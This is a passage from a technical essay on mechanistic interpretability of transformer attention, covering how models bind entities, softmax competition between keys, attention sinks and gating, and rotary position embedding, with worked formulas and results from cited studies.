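| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

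After the copy, the positional signal should lead to "jam", because the second question is about group 2. The lexical signal should lead to "ale", which Ann loves in the first text, and the reflexive signal should lead to "pie". If the copied vector carried none of these signals, the model would still answer "tea".

In nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, the positional signal mostly determined the answer for groups near the beginning or end of the list. In the middle of a list of 20, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from nearby groups. The lexical and reflexive signals mattered more there. Models relied mainly on the reflexive signal when the answer came first in its group and on the lexical signal when it came last.

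Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the signals in a formula for the logit of the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P,\, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three signals point to. The positional term is a bell curve that is wider for groups in the middle, while the other two terms each add weight to a single group. Fitted to Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that assigned all the probability to the positional group scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. The model's probabilities were averaged over 150 runs for each combination of indices, so the 0.95 doesn't measure how well the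 formula predicts individual answers.

Before retrieval begins, the reflexive signal is a pointer to the answer rather than the answer itself. The researchers changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word that didn't appear in the first. Copying the vector from the second text to the first just before the layer where retrieval begins didn't make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. At the earlier layer, the pointer had nothing to point to in the first text. Blocking attention from the last token to the answer also made the pointer useless, so its effect depends on the model attending to the answer.

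These results are compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that shifting the apparent positions of the words had little effect on which pairs the model kept together. The positional signal is about a group's place in the list, and earlier layers have already written it into the vectors, so moving the token afterward doesn't change it. Adding another pair at the start of the text would change it, because the second pair would become the third.

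### Tracing the features back

These cases still fit the broad view that heads attend because of features at the two positions, since "comes after 'cat'", "Zambian" and "second group" are all features. The objection, as with the matching triples, is that naming the pair of features doesn't explain how earlier layers produced them from the surrounding text.

Tracing a head's inputs back through the layers should give different results under the two readings. If feature pairs are a good explanation, a few nameable pairs should also explain each earlier step, and the trace should soon end at token identities or simple positions. If feature pairs only push the problem back to earlier layers, each step back should bring in more tokens and heads, until the explanation involves much of the passage.

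An induction head on random tokens is the best case for feature pairs, because the trace goes back one step to a head that attends to the previous token whatever it is, which needs no further explanation. The "Ivory" trace also goes back one step, but it ends at a head whose attention from "a" to "chikumbuso" still needs an explanation. SAE errors hid part of the trace for Haiku's "correct answer" feature.

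Results for binding are mixed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a model answer questions such as which box the medicine was in, and tested whether the question's "medicine" needed information from the list by blocking its attention to words there. When the model relied mainly on the reflexive signal, blocking attention to the word's earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%, so the query has to be traced back at least one more step. In a test of the lexical signal, accuracy was still 90% when the question's word couldn't attend to any of the listed items, so the word itself can explain the query. The key still depends on the surrounding text, because an earlier layer had to store each word with its partner. A positional tag needs the longest explanation, since it depends on how many groups came before.

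The same experiments show that researchers who remove one connection at a time can miss part of a circuit. With no attention blocked, accuracy was 98%. Blocking attention from the last token to the question's "medicine" in layers 11 to 16 reduced it to 37%, and also blocking attention to the token after "medicine" reduced it to 8%. Blocking attention to that next token alone lowered accuracy by only one percentage point, because the next token held a copy of the information that mattered only when attention to "medicine" was blocked.

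## Competition between tokens for attention

A key's attention weight can change a great deal while its own score stays the same. Suppose one key scores 4 and three others score 0. The first key's weight is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 3} = \frac{54.6}{57.6} \approx 0.95$$

If we add a token whose key scores 6, the first key's weight falls to 54.6/461, or about 0.12, because $e^6$ is about 403. The new key gets most of the remaining weight.

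What stays the same is the ratio between two keys' weights. Dividing one weight by the other cancels the denominator, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their scores. In both texts, the first key gets about 55 times as much attention as each key that scores 0. To see what the other keys contribute, collect them in a single number:

$$A_{qk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{qk} - L_{qk})}}, \qquad L_{qk} = \ln \sum_{j \le q,\; j \ne k} e^{s_{qj}}$$

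A key gets more than half the attention only if its score is above $L_{qk}$. This threshold is 1.1 in the first text and 6.0 in the second. One other key with a high score can raise it, and so can many keys with low scores. For example, 1,000 other keys that all score 0 set it at 6.9.

### Priorities without a three-way term

Luger and colleagues point out that a head can implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by giving A's keys higher scores than B's. The cancelling head in Anthropic's 2023 toy model prioritized tokens in this way. Each score depends on only two tokens, even though the rule involves three (the query, A and B), because A, when present, raises the threshold that B's score must exceed to receive attention.

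A head can also rank more than two tokens, though each extra rank requires higher scores. The highest-ranked token needs a gap of about 10 to get 95% of the attention against 1,000 tokens one rank below, so four ranked tokens above the filler would need scores up to 40. If only one token can occur at each rank, a gap of 3 between ranks is enough.

Wynroe and a co-author trained a toy model with one attention layer, two heads and no MLP, and the heads learned such rankings. Each text contains two signal tokens numbered 1 to 4, noise tokens numbered 5 to 11, and a final 0. At the 0, the model has to name the unordered pair of signal tokens, which has ten possible values, from {1, 1} to {4, 4}. With five-dimensional heads, the model made no mistakes.

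The first head attended to a 2 if there was one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The second head used the reverse order (1, 4, 3, 2). When the two signal tokens differ, each therefore gets the full attention of one head.

The rankings also let the heads' OV circuits use information about tokens they don't attend to. If the first head attends to a 4, the text can't contain a 2 or a 3, because the head would have attended to that instead. So the head can raise {1, 4} and {4, 4} and leave out {2, 4} and {3, 4}. An idealized version of the whole scheme looks like this:

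| Token attended to | Answers the first head raises | Answers the second head raises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 1} | {1, 1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} |
| 2 | {1, 2}, {2, 2}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} | {2, 2} |
| 3 | {1, 3}, {3, 3}, {3, 4} | {2, 3}, {3, 3} |
| 4 | {1, 4}, {4, 4} | {2, 4}, {3, 4}, {4, 4} |

In a text with a 3 and a 4, the first head attends to the 3 and the second to the 4. {3, 4} is the only pair that both heads support. The trained heads' outputs followed the pattern in the table, but less neatly.

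The first head still produces the same output whenever it attends to a 4. This output is useful because a 4 gets the most attention only in texts without a 2 or a 3, and training has matched the output to those texts.

A reader objected that the task doesn't need any of this. A single head can attend equally to both signal tokens and, for each one, add 2 to every answer that contains it once and 3 to the answer that contains it twice. For a 3 and a 4, the right answer gets 4 and no other gets more than 3. For two 3s, the right answer gets 6 and no other gets more than 4. The head needs only four dimensions, enough to give each signal token its own direction.

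One author agreed, and said they had found the same solution on paper before training anything. In retrospect, the author was less impressed by the work and had come to share the reader's view that it wasn't true superposition. But the author still defended the case of two heads with one dimension each, which also solved the task perfectly. The simple method isn't available in that case, and the author thought the heads did depend on the rankings.

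That case is harder to assess than the one with five dimensions because, according to the original write-up, heads with fewer than three dimensions sometimes split their attention between tokens in ways that were difficult to follow. The five-dimensional result is arguably more interesting here because training produced rankings even though a simpler solution existed, so heads may use competition even when it isn't necessary.

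### Rules about absent and repeated tokens

*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) looks for this kind of logic in GPT-2 small. The researchers trained an SAE on each attention head's output and tried to describe when the SAE's features activate, using rules about the features in the head's input.

The basic rule is a skip-gram, in which a feature for "English" might become active when a Canadian city appears somewhere before "speaks". An absence rule adds an exception, such as "unless the text mentions Montreal". To find absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took the strongest pair of query and key features for each output feature and searched for a distractor, another key feature that gets a higher score from the same query feature but lowers the output feature's activation when the head attends to it.

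One feature in the first layer is active on "com" at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" appears in the text. The weights show why:

| Key feature | Attention score with "com" | Effect on the output feature |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | +0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

Attending to "twitter" hardly lowers the feature directly. On these numbers, almost all the suppression comes from the attention that "://" loses. (The scores are for features with an activation of 1, so the gap in a real text also depends on how active the features are.)

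Distractors are common, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that over a fourth of first-layer features have one in one place, and over a third in another. Elsewhere it reports a majority, apparently counting all layers, since the share grows with depth. All these figures are rough because the search covered only one pair per feature. They also count distractors that exist in the weights, however often they occur in text. In text, between 5 and 25% of the examples that contained a skip-gram also contained its distractor.

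In those examples, the output feature was less active on average. Friedman and colleagues also tested this directly in the first layer by putting the distracting word at the start of texts that normally activated the feature. Activation fell, and fell further as they added more copies, up to four. Any added word takes some attention and shifts the later tokens' positions, so a comparison with neutral words would make this result more convincing.

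Counting rules depend on how often a token occurs. Suppose a head gives the same score to the first token of the text and every copy of "games", and a very low score to everything else. One copy of "games" then gets half the attention, two copies together get two thirds, and three get three quarters. An output feature with a threshold between these values becomes active only when the text has enough copies. If one word raises the output feature and another lowers it by the same amount, the head can also compare their counts, because the sum is positive only when the first word is more frequent. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that was more active when "games" appeared several times. They present only a few such cases and don't estimate how common these cases are.

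Only the skip-gram rules were tested for prediction. A rule list predicts that a feature is active if the text contains any of the listed pairs, whatever else the text contains. About 100 pairs described most features well. Features in later layers needed more pairs and were still described less well.

This result may understate the importance of competition, because the test compared the texts on which a feature was most active with random texts on which it was inactive. A random text rarely contains "://" followed by "com", so the test included few cases where the pair was present but a distractor had switched the feature off. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation favours rules that cover the active cases over rules that avoid false alarms. A rule list that omitted the "twitter" exception would score almost as well in this test, even though it would be wrong about every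 link to Twitter.

### Where attention goes when nothing matches

The softmax weights always sum to one, even when no key matches the query. If 1,000 keys all score 0, the head outputs an average of the entire text. Trained models mostly avoid this by putting the spare attention on the first token, which is often a special marker for the start of the text. Researchers call a token that attracts attention this way an attention sink.

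An attention sink is the fallback in a rule of the form "attend to A if it is present, otherwise B". If the first token scores 10 and 1,000 others score 0, the first token gets 96% of the attention until a key with a much higher score appears. If the head copies almost nothing from the first token, it then adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. They argue that sinks help by limiting how much information the model mixes between tokens.

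The causal mask makes the first token a convenient fallback. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later position can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. No other token changes its vector, so it can serve as the same fallback for every query in the text.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how Llama and Qwen models produce a sink:

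1. At the first position, each head has only one token to attend to, so the attention layer applies the same linear map in every text.
2. This map turns the vector towards a direction that one or two early MLPs amplify enormously, which leaves extreme values in a few dimensions.
3. Normalization then divides by a very large number, and the token's other features nearly vanish. What remains is almost the same vector for any first token.
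4. Some heads have queries that lie close to the resulting key, so they give it a high score by default.

In the seven models Sun and colleagues examined, more than 98% of the vocabulary developed these extreme values when placed first, and few did at later positions. The features that attract attention to a sink therefore have little to do with the token's identity. But sinks can form without the extreme values. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with a different normalization step, the values disappeared and sinks became more common.

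Sinks can also make attention weights depend less on the surrounding text. If a sink's key is nearly constant, its score depends only on the query, and the sink can set a threshold that the rest of the text hardly changes. Suppose a key scores 12, a sink scores 10 and 1,000 fillers each score 0. The key's weight is 0.88, and doubling the number of fillers only reduces it to 0.87. Without a sink, a key that scores 9 would start at 0.89 and drop to 0.80. In a head with such a sink, the features at the two positions nearly determine the weight, as long as the text contains no second good match.

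### Whether softmax makes sinks necessary

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proved that a softmax head must use a sink to solve some tasks. In the task it studied, every text begins with a start token that has no content, and one later token is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token, and at every other position it must output zero.

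According to the theorem, a one-layer softmax model with a small enough worst-case error must, with high probability, put nearly all its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger. The model's output at those positions has to be zero, so if it gave an ordinary token substantial weight there, its OV circuit would have to map that token to nearly zero. It can't, because the same circuit has to include the token's content in the average at the trigger. Only the start token can receive this attention without causing error, because its content is never part of the average.

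Ran-Milo then replaced the softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens. These weights don't have to add up to one, so a head can give every token a weight of zero. Models trained on 16-token texts developed strong sinks with softmax and none with ReLU, and their accuracy was comparable.

For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, at least one head had no sink. The task is also artificial, so the theorem doesn't establish how many of the sinks in language models exist for this reason.

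It also doesn't imply that sinks require softmax. Ran-Milo mentions Mamba, which carries a running state through the text instead of computing attention, as an architecture without sinks. However, *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that Mamba models do have first-token sinks, which become stronger with depth. Mamba has no explicit attention weights, so the paper measures a "hidden attention" reconstructed from the model and adapts an existing sink measure to it. This choice may partly explain the disagreement. If the result holds up, softmax is one cause of sinks and the first token's special position may be another.

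### What a gate replaces

A sink can turn down a whole head. Suppose the head copies nothing from the sink, and write $v_k$ for what it copies from token $k$. Let $g_q$ be the share of attention that goes to all the other tokens. Then the head's output is

$$\sum_k A_{qk}\, v_k = g_q \sum_{k \ne \text{sink}} \frac{A_{qk}}{g_q}\, v_k, \qquad g_q = 1 - A_{q,\text{sink}}$$

The fractions $A_{qk}/g_q$ are the weights that the softmax would produce without the sink. The sink therefore multiplies the output by $g_q$ without changing the other tokens' relative shares. In a head that sends 96% of its attention to the sink, $g_q$ is 0.04.

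A model can do this directly if it has a gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output $y_q$ by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the residual stream at the query:

$$\tilde{y}_q = \sigma(W_g\, x_q) \odot y_q$$

With gating, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. The gated models also predicted text somewhat better, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the extra nonlinearity and to gates that are often close to zero. The improvement is therefore not evidence that sinks themselves do much harm. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) points out that such a gate can have a separate value for every dimension, so it can let some features through and block others. A sink that contributes nothing can only scale the whole output.

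Sun and colleagues varied what the gate could respond to. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and measured a sink ratio, which reflects how common sinks are across a model's heads.

| What the gate depends on | Sink ratio | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Nothing: one learned constant per head | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Position of the query | 41.1% | 10.1 |
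| Token embedding of the query | 31.1% | 10.0 |
| Residual stream at the query, one gate per head | 6.4% | 10.1 |

The last two rows bear on the narrow view that token identities are enough to determine attention patterns. A gate that depended only on the query token's identity replaced about a third of the sinks, while one that could also use contextual features replaced most of them. So whether a head should contribute at a given position seems to depend largely on what earlier layers have written there. Sun and colleagues similarly conclude that sinks act as a gate that responds to the preceding text.

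They suggest that this gate mainly lets some heads focus their attention on nearby text. When they trained models only on predictions made at least 1,024 tokens into a text, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% or less. With a minimum of 2,048 tokens, it was 1.2% in one model and 5.8% in another.

The claim that heads copy nothing from sinks is only approximately true. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes sink tokens as uninformative. But *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites recent work in which the sink carries global information that affects the output. If a head copies something useful from the first token, high attention to that token doesn't mean the head is inactive.

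### Explaining why one key beat another

Current tools for feature explanations don't look for competition automatically. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss any priority rule because they examined each query-key pair separately. They want to know how often heads use such rules and whether the rules are fundamental to how attention works. QK attribution has a similar gap, since Kamath and colleagues still search for inhibitory effects by hand.

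One way forward is to explain why a head attended to key $k$ rather than key $j$. The algebra for such a contrastive attribution is already available, because the logarithm of the ratio of two weights is the difference between their scores:

$$\ln \frac{A_{qk}}{A_{qj}} = s_{qk} - s_{qj} = \frac{x_q^\top W_{QK}\,(x_k - x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Expanding $x_k - x_j$ into features gives a list of pairs as before, except that a feature equally active at both keys cancels out. Suppose the "Aunt Sally" text also mentioned a friend called Tom. A feature for names in general would help explain why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than to a verb, but not why they attended more to "Sally" than to "Tom". The features for names of aunts and uncles would help explain that. The SAE's errors at the two keys generally don't cancel, so a contrast is useful only if the features account for most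 of the difference.

The researcher also has to choose which competing key to use for comparison. A text of 1,000 tokens has up to 999 of them, and most are uninteresting. Comparing a key with the average of all the others, as Franco, Loughridge and Crovella did, avoids the choice but gives a high-scoring competitor no more weight than a low-scoring one. The key with the next-highest score is usually a better choice. In a head with an attention sink, that key will often be the first token, and the comparison then explains why the head was active at all.

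No contrast within a single text can reveal an absence rule, because the token that matters isn't there. For that, one has to compare two texts. The threshold from the start of this section makes the comparison exact:

$$\ln \frac{A_{qk}}{1 - A_{qk}} = s_{qk} - L_{qk}$$

The change in the left side between the two texts equals the change in the key's own score minus the change in the threshold. In the opening example, the left side falls from 2.9 to −2.0 entirely because the threshold rises. Applying this split to many pairs of texts would show how often attention moves because of a competing token and how often because the original pair's score has changed.

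To choose the second text, a researcher has to guess which missing token would have won. The head's table of feature pairs can supply candidates, since it lists every key feature that would score higher with the same query feature. Friedman and colleagues found their distractors with this kind of search. Many candidates will never occur with the original pair in real text, so the researcher still has to find or write texts that contain both and check whether the attention moves.

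## Position and distance

Many current language models use rotary position embedding, which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. The same two features can therefore raise the score when their tokens are neighbours and lower it when the tokens are six apart, even if both residual stream vectors stay the same.

### How rotation brings in distance

A head with rotary embedding splits each query and key into pairs of entries and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It turns each arrow by an angle that grows with the token's position before comparing queries with keys. At a frequency of $\theta$ radians per token, an arrow at position 10 turns by $10\theta$ and one at position 11 by $11\theta$. The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so position affects the score only through the distance between the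 tokens.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, write the score as a sum of waves. With $\Delta = q - k$ for the distance, and with the usual scaling,

$$s_{qk} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{d_{\text{head}}/2} A_\ell \cos(\theta_\ell\, \Delta + \varphi_\ell)$$

Here $A_\ell$ is the length of the query's arrow times the length of the key's, and the offset $\varphi_\ell$ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation. Both $A_\ell$ and $\varphi_\ell$ depend on the features at the two tokens, while the model's designers fix the frequencies $\theta_\ell$ in advance.

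Suppose a feature pair acts through a single part with a frequency of 0.5 and no offset. The second column below gives the pair's contribution as a share of its full value. The third column adds an equally strong part that turns too slowly for these distances to affect it.

| Distance | Fast part alone | Fast and slow parts together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.88 |
| 6 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.98 | 1.98 |

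At distance 13 the fast arrow has turned about once, so the pair contributes almost fully again. A real head with 128 dimensions mixes 64 frequencies, which in the classic setting range from 1 to about 0.000115 radians per token. The fastest repeats about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000.

In the expansion of the score into feature pairs, the fixed table $G$ becomes a different table for each distance:

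$$G_{ij}(\Delta) = \frac{d_i^\top W_Q^\top R_\Delta W_K\, d_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

$R_\Delta$ is the rotation that a distance of $\Delta$ tokens produces. A text of 1,000 tokens uses 1,000 of these tables, for distances 0 to 999. The tables aren't independent, because every entry is a sum of the same 64 waves, so 64 strengths and 64 offsets fix its value at all distances. The weights determine every table, so the text affects only which one applies to a given pair of tokens.

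Rotation also stops some terms from cancelling in the softmax. For example, the term that combines the query bias and the key bias now varies with distance. A head can therefore attend more to tokens at a certain distance even when no feature at either token favours that distance.

### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

Cheng and colleagues looked for heads of this kind in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran each model on 500 long texts, cut to 6,000 tokens, and averaged the attention weight that each head gave to the token exactly $\Delta$ positions back. They left out the first four positions because the start of a text attracts spare attention. A head qualified if its average weight at some distance was at least 0.1. For a token halfway through the text, that is 300 times the weight each position would get if attention were spread equally. All three models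 had such heads at distances below five, including heads that attend to the current token.

The researchers then replaced the texts with random tokens drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary. Average weights at the same distances were generally comparable to those on real text or higher, and most heads kept more than half of their original value. Random tokens still have identities, but one token's identity doesn't help predict the token before it, so the preference must come mainly from distance.

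To see how, Cheng and colleagues stacked each head's queries, before rotation, into a matrix and measured how much of the sum of its squared singular values came from the largest one. A share of 1 would mean all queries lie along a single direction. They did the same for the keys. In each model, the average share in fixed-distance heads was above 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, and lower in other heads. The lengths of queries and keys also varied little. If the queries and keys are nearly the same for every token, $A_\ell$ and $\varphi_\ell$ are nearly constant, and only the distance can change the score.

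This measurement supports a weaker claim than the paper's summary, which describes both queries and keys as nearly identical across tokens. If only the keys are nearly identical, features at the query can still determine the distance, and if only the queries are, features at the key can still affect attention. Even a share of 0.9 allows deviations about a third as long as the common vector. The random-token test is better evidence because it measures attention directly, though a head can meet the threshold of 0.1 while most of its attention goes elsewhere.

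The near-identical query and key vectors are surprising because their residual streams differ greatly and the query and key weights aren't low-rank. Cheng and colleagues explain this similarity for the first layer. In Gemma and Llama, all token embeddings have a similar component along a direction that the head's weights pick out. Qwen instead adds large constant bias vectors to its queries and keys.

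The waves favor a particular distance $\Delta^*$ only if their offsets are close to $-\theta_\ell \Delta^*$, so that they all peak there and fall out of step elsewhere. This preference comes mostly from the fast waves, since slow ones hardly change from one token to the next. When the researchers left about a tenth of the parts unrotated, the average weight at the preferred distance fell most if those parts came from the fastest third of the frequencies, and least if they came from the slowest third.

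They also proved that training can produce such a head. Their two-layer model learns to predict a number from examples in the text, each an input followed by its label. Under assumptions based on the measurements, the first layer learns to attend almost entirely to the previous token, and the second layer finds the examples that match the question. The proof doesn't explain why a head would use position rather than content, because the first layer's query and key weights can respond only to the component that all tokens share.

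Llama and Qwen also had heads with a preference for distances between 500 and 5,000 tokens, such as 937 and 1,934 in two Qwen heads. These preferences also persisted when the input was random tokens, but the threshold for identifying them was only 0.001, so they may describe a small part of what those heads do. Cheng and colleagues skipped distances from 5 to 499 because they expected the related meanings of nearby tokens to make the result harder to interpret.

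Fixed-distance heads are the clearest case where the features of the two tokens hardly matter. Distance alone predicts a good part of these heads' attention.

### How heads divide between content and position

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines purely positional and purely symbolic attention by what happens to a head's scores when the key vectors are shuffled among the earlier positions. A head acts positionally on a text if the score at each position stays the same, and symbolically if each score moves with its key vector. It can do both only if all the earlier keys have equal scores. If two keys had different scores, swapping them could not both leave the score at each position unchanged and move each score with its key.

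The researchers measured how close each head in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model came to these extremes on a text with 256 names and favourite colours. Early layers were more positional and late layers more symbolic. Behaviour was mostly symbolic when the question was about the first name, and gradually became mostly positional as the name asked about moved towards the end. The labels therefore describe a head's behaviour on one text, and the same head may behave differently on another.

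Within a head, the slowly rotating parts tended to behave symbolically and the moderately fast ones positionally. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) explains that distance affects the lowest frequencies least, so they are the most useful for comparing meanings. Long distances can still affect them, though. At a frequency of 0.0001 radians per token, a feature pair with no offset contributes −0.84 times its full value at a distance of 100,000 tokens. Llama 3's slowest parts turn at about 1/500,000 of a radian per token, so at the same distance they contribute 0.98 times their full value.

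Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, compares heads without running any text. The method takes the score at distance zero as the content part and calls the change at other distances the positional part:

$$s_{qk} \propto x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k + x_q^\top P(\Delta)\, x_k, \qquad P(\Delta) = W_Q^\top (R_\Delta - I)\, W_K$$

For each head, Bento divides the squared size of $P(\Delta)$ by that of $W_{QK}$ and averages over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Induction heads tended to have a low ratio, which fits their task of finding a matching token at any distance, but not every head with a low ratio is an induction head. The rank correlation between the ratio and a measure of induction was between −0.55 and −0.74 in four models. The ten strongest induction heads had ratios in the lowest 7% of heads in one model and the lowest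 30% in another.

Bento points out that the ratio measures how much a head could respond to distance, not how much it does on real text. It gives equal weight to every direction in the residual stream, including those that real tokens rarely use. The name "positional part" is also slightly misleading, since $P(\Delta)$ still multiplies the features at both tokens. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) makes the same point about rotary embedding in general, which modulates the interactions between token contents rather than adding a separate positional term.

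Previous-token heads are closer to the other extreme. In three models, *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.42 to 0.53 between how much a head attended to the previous token and how much of its rotary part depended on whether the key came before or after the query.

Many useful heads need information about both content and position. "Round and Round We Go!" describes one that attends to an apostrophe only when it is the previous token. Urrutia and colleagues proved that a simple one-layer model can't find the last of several occurrences of a symbol with a head that is purely positional or purely symbolic, but can with a head that has one unrotated part and one slowly rotating part. Choosing the nearest of several titles before "Sally" would be a similar problem.

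A feature of the query token can also set the distance at which a head attends. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a 12-layer model with one head per layer to follow instructions such as "2", meaning "go back two tokens". Some heads learned nearly identical keys and gave each number a query at a different angle, so that rotation lined it up with the key at the right distance. The token at the key had almost no effect on the attention. In a parallel task that required following matching letters, the heads became symbolic, and the model could handle much longer texts than in the number task.

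### Position stored in the residual stream

GPT-2 doesn't use rotary embedding. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so position is already a feature in the residual stream. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used this to split the first-layer keys of GPT-2 small into a position part and a content part. Their scores add, so their exponentials multiply:

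$$A_{qk} \approx \frac{\text{pos}_{qk}\;\text{content}_{qk}}{\sum_{j \le q} \text{pos}_{qj}\;\text{content}_{qj}}$$

The factor $\text{pos}_{qk}$ is the weight the key would receive if all tokens were identical. Normalization makes the split approximate, but in the six heads that Gibson analysed, the approximation typically put only about 5% of the attention on the wrong tokens. In some of the layer's heads, the positional factor favoured nearby tokens; in others, it declined slowly with distance or was almost uniform. The current token changed these shapes only slightly.

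In all six heads, attention declines slowly with distance and responds weakly to content. Each head averages over many tokens, so the softmax denominator stays fairly stable and competition between tokens matters less. Together the heads give later parts of the model a summary of the surrounding text. One neuron uses this summary to distinguish Commonwealth from American English, with words such as "colour" and "Labour" counting towards the first and "color" and "Texas" towards the second. A head whose attention depends mostly on position can therefore help produce contextual features.

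A model can in principle work out a token's position even without a position signal. Suppose a head attends equally to all tokens so far and the first token is distinctive. The first token gets a tenth of the attention at position 10 and a hundredth at position 100, so the amount copied from it indicates the position.

Rotary embedding encodes distance in tokens, but some tasks need a different measure of position. To break lines at a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters have passed since the last line break. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "interpretability" adds 16 characters in two tokens, while two short words might add five. Earlier layers have to combine the tokens' lengths and write the running count into the residual stream. The line-width head that Luger and colleagues studied helps track this count. A later head can then use the count like any other feature, and QK attribution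 can list it as part of a pair.

### Whether position counts as context

Inserting 20 tokens between a query and a key changes the rotation by the same amount whatever those tokens mean, so rotary distance is contextual only in a limited sense. It counts against the narrow view, because the identities of two tokens don't include the distance between them, but it gives little support to the idea that heads depend on the content of the surrounding text. A character count and a feature such as "second group in the list" are fully contextual, because the first depends on which tokens the text contains and the second depends on how the text is organized.

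The feature account can include rotary distance by replacing each entry in the table with a curve over token distance. Kamath and colleagues expect QK attribution to extend to rotary embedding. This is easy for a single text, because the distance between any two tokens is known and one can use the table for that distance. A rule meant for many texts needs the whole curve. For example, the curve for "first name" and "title preceding name" would show whether the nearest title has an advantage over more distant ones.

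Franco, Rohr and colleagues keep a single matrix by applying the rotation to the token vectors instead, but the same property then has a different direction at each position.

Fixed-distance heads need a simpler description than a list of feature pairs. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a head's average query and average key to track how each rotary part's contribution to the attention score changes with distance. Adding these contributions gives a single curve of score against distance, which should describe much of what a previous-token head does. The curve doesn't account for tokens whose vectors are far from the average, and these often serve as attention sinks. Subtracting such a curve from a head's scores before listing feature pairs would show how much of the head's preference is left to explain by features.
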